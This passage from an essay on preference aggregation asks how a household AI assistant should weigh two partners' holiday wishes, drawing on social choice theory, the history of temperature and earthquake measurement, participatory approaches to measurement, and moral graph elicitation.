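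With two people, a single number is enough. Let w be the weight of one unit of Ben's utility relative to one of Ana's (the inverse of the exchange rate in the section on normalisation rules). The coast then totals 1, the city 0.2 + 0.9w and the mountains w. The coast wins if w is below 0.89, the city wins from there up to 2, and the mountains win above 2. Most of the earlier rules amount to choosing a point on this line:

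| Rule or unit | w | Booking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one, with the cruise included | 0.50 | Coast |
| Sum-to-one | 0.63 | Coast |
| Variance | 0.96 | City |
| Zero-one on the three plans, and so relative utilitarianism | 1 | City |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | City |
| A day of leave as the unit | 1 | City |
| Max-mean | 1.64 | City |
| A pound as the unit | 2.5 | Mountains |
| Choice noise, or just noticeable differences | 3 | Mountains |

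More of these rules pick the city than any other option, but that isn't a reason to book it. Several of the rules are closely related, and someone could change which option leads by inventing a few more.

The more the assistant can narrow down w, the more it can conclude. Suppose the list also includes a campsite, which scores 0.3 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, and staying at home, which scores 0 for both.

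| What the assistant knows about w | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| It is positive | Any trip beats staying at home |
| It lies between 0.5 and 3 | The coast, city and mountains also all beat the campsite |
| It lies between 0.5 and 1.9 | The city also beats the mountains |
| It lies between 0.9 and 1.9 | The city beats everything, but the coast and the mountains remain unranked |
| It is 1.2 | City, mountains, coast, campsite, home |

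Like Nero's fire on a smaller scale, the campsite can't be ruled out by the Pareto condition, because Ben prefers it to the coast and Ana prefers it to both the city and the mountains. Yet every rule in the first table ranks it below all three. The assistant can also settle on the city without ranking the other plans. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) shows how to find the least amount of comparison needed to rank two given options. To rank the city against the mountains, for example, the assistant only has to establish whether w is below 2.

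Sen thinks rather limited comparisons are often enough for a social decision. Pivato gives examples such as disaster relief, moving money from the extremely rich to the destitute, and quarantining a few people to protect millions. In these cases, one side has a great deal at stake. Ana and Ben's disagreement is much closer, and if w could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, the assistant can't rank any of their three holidays above another.

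It could then refuse to choose, but that would leave the couple at home, which all of these measures rank last. A better use of a partial ordering is to rule out the campsite and let Ana and Ben choose among the remaining options some other way.

Somebody also has to decide which measures are defensible. If the developer drops the pound, on the grounds that Ben's money shouldn't buy him influence, and drops choice noise because it rewards people for answering consistently, the upper limit falls to 1.64 and the mountains are ruled out. Those reasons are good, but they are moral. The choice of scale is in dispute as well as w. On the scale built from judgements of gaps, the city scores 0.5 for each person and doesn't win outright at any value of w. If the developer admits both scales, the city's lead is no longer robust, even when w is exactly 1.

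### Deriving the measure from principles

A developer who needs one value of w could derive it from axioms. Sen points out that any such derivation must come close to an impossibility theorem. Each axiom rules out some ways of combining people's wishes. The axioms select one way only if they rule out all the others, and then adding any requirement it fails leaves none. Sen therefore thinks the issue is how reasonable the axioms are and how much they cover.

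The proofs are all correct, so they don't help us choose between rival sets of axioms. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom leads to a w of 1, the form of equal say that MacAskill and colleagues prefer leads to 0.96, and Argenziano and Gilboa's Consistency axiom leads to 3. The couple goes to the mountains under Consistency and to the city under the other two.

Deriving a rule from axioms makes the disagreement easier to discuss. Ana and Ben may have no opinion on whether to divide by a standard deviation, but they can argue about whether a difference that somebody can't notice should count. If they both reject that axiom, they have a reason to reject the rule.

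However, axioms that look harmless one at a time can together have a consequence that nobody would have accepted. Sen gives an example from Arrow's theorem. Arrow deliberately excluded comparisons of utility, but his other conditions together also imply that a rule can depend only on how people rank the options, not on what the options are. Economists call this property "neutrality", which Sen considers a flattering name for a restriction on information. It would stop a government from considering that one policy leaves incomes more unequal than another, and the assistant from considering that Ben chose the last three holidays.

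We have to check the axioms and their results against each other. Pattanaik and Xu did this when they proved that their three axioms on freedom require us to measure it by counting options, and took the theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. A rule that survives this check isn't arbitrary, but it is only as well supported as the weakest principle behind it.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

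Physicists once had a problem much like the developer's when they wanted to measure temperature before anyone had a correct thermometer to compare theirs with. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes explain the difficulty. We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. That requires a law connecting the two, but to test the law, we would need to know the temperature already.

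Early thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had marked those points as 0 and 100. In between, they disagreed:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ana's utilities have the same problem. Her worst plan scores 0 and her best scores 1 on both scales, but the city scores 0.2 when the assistant asks about gambles and 0.5 when it asks about gaps.

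In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury came closest, with a reading of 48.7. But the test works only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which John Dalton, among others, denied.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Regnault's test relies on what Chang calls the principle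 of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through an ideal heat engine that nobody can build. To connect this definition to actual instruments, physicists assumed that the air thermometer was roughly right and used it to estimate how far real air departs from an ideal gas. They could then use the estimate to correct the thermometer, and repeat the process with the corrected readings. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Thomson and James Joule's first correction was only about 0.4 degrees at 300 degrees. According to the NYU notes, Chang holds that true values exist only once somebody has found a successful way to measure them, so physicists were not approaching values that already existed. Physicists didn't have to justify every step on its own, as long as each stage improved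 on the last. But according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, they needed trained judgement about when the agreement was good enough to build on.

The lack of a standard for wishes therefore needn't prevent a developer from finding a non-arbitrary measure of them. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell should count as measurement, and that they improve through the same kind of iteration as measurements of temperature. Their argument is useful here because smell is much closer to a wish than a boiler's temperature is.

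But iteration requires some agreement between instruments. The NYU notes raise the possibility that several types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test and still disagreed with one another, in which case the test could not have decided between them. Hung found roughly this pattern in language models, where similar instruments agreed with each other but forced choices disagreed with the numerical ramp. People's preference reversals between choosing and pricing are a milder case.

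When different types of instrument do agree, that can be a strong reason to trust them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, but each method relied on an assumption nobody had established. According to the NYU notes, Chang concludes that the critics' standards were no better founded than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement gives us limited but true knowledge of "fixed points" that stay the same across procedures. A developer might find a few of these in Ana's wishes. If she puts the coast first whether she chooses, rates, bets or pays, the questionnaire probably isn't creating that preference.

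I expect much less agreement about w, which is 1 when measured in days of leave, 2.5 in pounds and 3 by choice noise. These might be poor measurements of one quantity, the strength of a wish, or good measurements of different quantities, such as wealth and consistency. The principle of single value applies only if there is one quantity. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* makes a related point, that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. Redefining the degree also doesn't affect who gets a holiday, but changing w can.

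Suppose brain scans, sacrifices and self-reports one day all indicated that Ben wants the mountains 2.5 times as much as Ana wants the coast. How strongly they feel would then be a matter of evidence. Ana could accept the figure and still say that a couple should share their holidays fairly, instead of always going where the keener person wants to go.

### Asking the people whom the measure affects

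If choosing a measure requires a moral judgement, perhaps the people affected should make the choice. Ohnesorge reviews several proposals of this kind. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian developed a measure of well-being with a British charity's staff and the people it helps. Those people helped to define well-being and choose the questions. A project with a Canadian mental health service went further and planned to revise its choices repeatedly, based on how the service turned out.

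The UK's Office for National Statistics involved the public less directly. It ran an online poll, "What matters to you?", in which people could judge how suitable different measures of well-being were, and it consulted the answers when choosing between them. Alexandrova sees this as an honest effort to canvass diverse views, and thinks it arguably gives the measure a form of objectivity.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder would ask the whole public or its elected representatives, not just the people closest to the measure. Schroeder argues, for instance, that measures of health-related quality of life should reflect egalitarian values because most citizens hold egalitarian views about health. If scientists adapt their measures to particular groups, the public may stop trusting them. Schroeder makes an exception for explicitly antidemocratic values, such as racism.

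For the household assistant, Alexandrova and Fabian's approach would have Ana and Ben discuss how it should weigh their wishes, while Schroeder's would have the developer use a national survey to find out what most people consider fair. The couple may know things that the survey can't include, such as that Ben gave up last year's holiday to look after Ana's mother. But the survey protects Ana if Ben always wins their arguments.

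Roberts and colleagues call an index number legitimate if it respects cultural, legal and organisational constraints. They don't define legitimacy precisely, but one of their cases shows why it matters how a number is used. Body mass index divides a person's weight in kilograms by the square of their height in metres, and doctors class anyone at 30 or above as obese. Some Pacific societies have historically valued fatness, and on Nauru families fattened up young women because they associated it with fertility and beauty. The index is calculated the same way there as elsewhere, but Roberts and colleagues conclude that it wouldn't be legitimate there to move from the index to medical treatment. Similarly, Ana might let the assistant calculate how many pounds each holiday is worth to her, and object only when it uses the figures to give richer people more say.

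### The objection from earthquakes

Ohnesorge argues that this approach depends on a premise its supporters haven't defended. Because people's values differ between groups and change over time, a measure that follows them must be able to take many forms, and the evidence must leave room for all of these forms to succeed as measurements. By success, Ohnesorge means that scientists have justified at least an interval scale, so that differences between the numbers are meaningful. Physicists often needed decades or centuries to justify one such scale.

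The main example is earthquake size. Nineteenth-century scientists used intensity scales such as the ten-level Rossi–Forel scale, whose criteria range from seismograph readings to "general panic" and a "great disaster". Ordinary people could check most of these themselves, and they helped with the measuring by sending in reports. The resulting maps showed where the ground shook hardest, which helped to decide where to restrict building. So the scales measured what people cared about.

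The earthquake intensity levels weren't quantitative. Nobody had a reason to think that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from V to VII. The criteria for the levels could also conflict, with the seismograph indicating one level and the damage to buildings another for the same earthquake in the same place.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gives each earthquake a single magnitude,

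M = log₁₀(A / A₀),

where A is the largest swing on a seismogram and A₀ is the swing that a standard earthquake would produce at the same distance. Keiiti Aki later replaced it with a scale based on an earthquake's moment, which multiplies the area of the fault that slipped by how far it slipped and how rigid the rock is. Seismologists can measure the moment consistently with different instruments and in different regions, differences on the scale have a clear physical meaning, and the scale has helped them discover details of the Earth's interior.

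To get there, seismologists had to change the meaning of "earthquake size" from what happens to people and buildings to what happens at the source. A single number per earthquake is of little use for deciding which streets are dangerous. Seismologists also stopped involving the public. In this century they have had to revive intensity scales, with reports from ordinary people, to make progress on reducing risk.

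Ohnesorge turns this into a dilemma. Suppose scientists should align the value-laden choices in a measure with the values of the people affected. Suppose also that quantifying something means redefining it, and that the new definition often can't serve the values the old one served. Then scientists often shouldn't quantify. Anyone who still wants to quantify has to reject one of these premises, and Ohnesorge rejects the first. The well-being projects aren't counterexamples, because nobody has shown that their scales are quantitative.

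This is a single case, and Ohnesorge describes it as rare. Seismologists studied intensity for about a century without making it quantitative, which suggests but doesn't prove that they couldn't have. The case may also be a poor guide to wishes. An earthquake has a mechanism that works the same way whether or not anyone lives nearby, so seismologists could stop measuring what people cared about and still be measuring earthquakes. A developer who did the same would no longer be measuring respect for people's wishes.

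The objection is also stronger for some of the developer's choices than for others. Ana and Ben can't vote to make her utility for the city 0.6 if she accepts gambles that put it at 0.2. As Ohnesorge says, the evidence has to override their values there. But her answers don't constrain w, so the couple can choose it without distorting a measurement. Ohnesorge agrees that measures need political legitimacy and suggests looking for it elsewhere, perhaps in whether a scale serves people's interests in the medium or long term. That idea still needs to be developed, and applying it to the assistant would require measuring people's interests.

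### Combining opinions about the measure

Participation has another difficulty. If people disagree about the measure, somebody has to combine their opinions, and that seems to take another measure. Sen says in a footnote to his Nobel lecture that if comparisons between people are just opinions or value judgements, combining them "looks like a social choice exercise on its own".

Averaging people's opinions about w can give different results depending on how the opinions are expressed. Suppose Ana thinks that w should be 0.5 and Ben thinks that it should be 3. The average is 1.75, so the assistant books the city. But if they state the same opinions as Ana's weight relative to Ben's, the numbers are 2 and 1/3. Their average is 1.17, which corresponds to a w of 0.86, so the assistant books the coast. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, gives a w of 1.22 either way.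 Roberts and colleagues show that comparing geometric means makes sense even when everyone uses their own unit, but they add that this doesn't make the comparison useful. Ana can also still get her way by exaggerating. If she claims that w should be 0.01, the geometric mean falls to 0.17 and the assistant books the coast.

Voting helps in some cases. If an odd number of people each have a favourite value of w, and like other values less the further away they are, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote, whichever way round they write the ratio. But suppose three friends are dividing all the weight among themselves, and each wants as much as possible. Whatever division they start from, two of them can vote to take some from the third. Sen describes majority rule as thoroughly inconsistent in problems like this, such as dividing a cake among people who care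 only about their own slices.

That is a reason to ask many people for a general rule, before they know whether they will be in Ana's position or Ben's. It favours Schroeder's approach over asking the couple, at least for setting the assistant's defaults.

The regress defeats the claim that asking people is a neutral way to choose a measure, but it doesn't defeat participation altogether. It matters in practice only as long as people's disagreements change the outcome. If everyone who takes part favours a w somewhere between 0.9 and 1.9, the assistant can book the city without combining their opinions. People can also accept a procedure without thinking that it measures anything. Ana and Ben might agree to take turns, going to the coast one year and the mountains the next. Taking turns isn't neutral either, since over two years it gives each of them an average of 0.5, while the city every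 year would give Ana 0.2 and Ben 0.9. Ben may well object, but if he accepts, they have a booking and a reason for it, and they don't need a further measure to judge whether they were right to agree.

### Describing values instead of scoring them

Some researchers would rather stop representing what people care about as utilities. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align AI systems together with the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and regulators. They argue that a preference ordering can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad, and doesn't record why people have those preferences. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't determine what helping a student with a take-home exam would involve. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what form a value has to take but not which values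 people should have, much as a grammar specifies how to form sentences but not what to say.

Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. People who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm uses the graph of these judgements to pick out the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

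This could help Ana and Ben a great deal. If the assistant learned that Ana wants the coast because her sister lives there, and Ben wants the mountains because he needs a week of silence, it could look for a quiet cabin an hour from her sister's house. It could not have found that option from a table of utilities for three plans. Edelman and colleagues also point out that developers who use ordinary preference learning can ask about only a few of infinitely many possible comparisons, so in choosing them they already rely on some theory of what matters to people.

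When no such cabin exists, the problem of choosing a measure returns. The algorithm needs a rule for weighing judgements from people who disagree about which value is wiser, and those judgements might even form a cycle, as votes can. Before building the graph, the method also filters out slogans and values that are merely instrumental, so somebody has to decide what counts as a slogan. Edelman and colleagues list the formal properties of such methods as an open question and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. The 89% figure is good evidence that people will accept the procedure, which matters for legitimacy, but not that the algorithm found the wisest values.

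Describing a person's life by several things, such as health, freedom and friendship, instead of a single utility raises a further problem, which Pivato credits to Kenneth Arrow. We no longer have to compare people's feelings, but we do have to combine the parts. In the Tanner Lectures, Sen notes that a list of what matters is enough to rank one life above another if the first has more of something on the list and no less of anything else. Otherwise, the list needs weights, and it is hard to justify using the same weights for two people who want very different lives.

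Some of Edelman and colleagues' own proposals require numbers. They suggest that an intermediary could bargain with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay each company according to how much it contributes to those users' flourishing, as the users understand it. They want a description of flourishing that resists manipulation and is easy to model mathematically. If one payment depends on both Ana's flourishing and Ben's, the contract has to specify a value for w.
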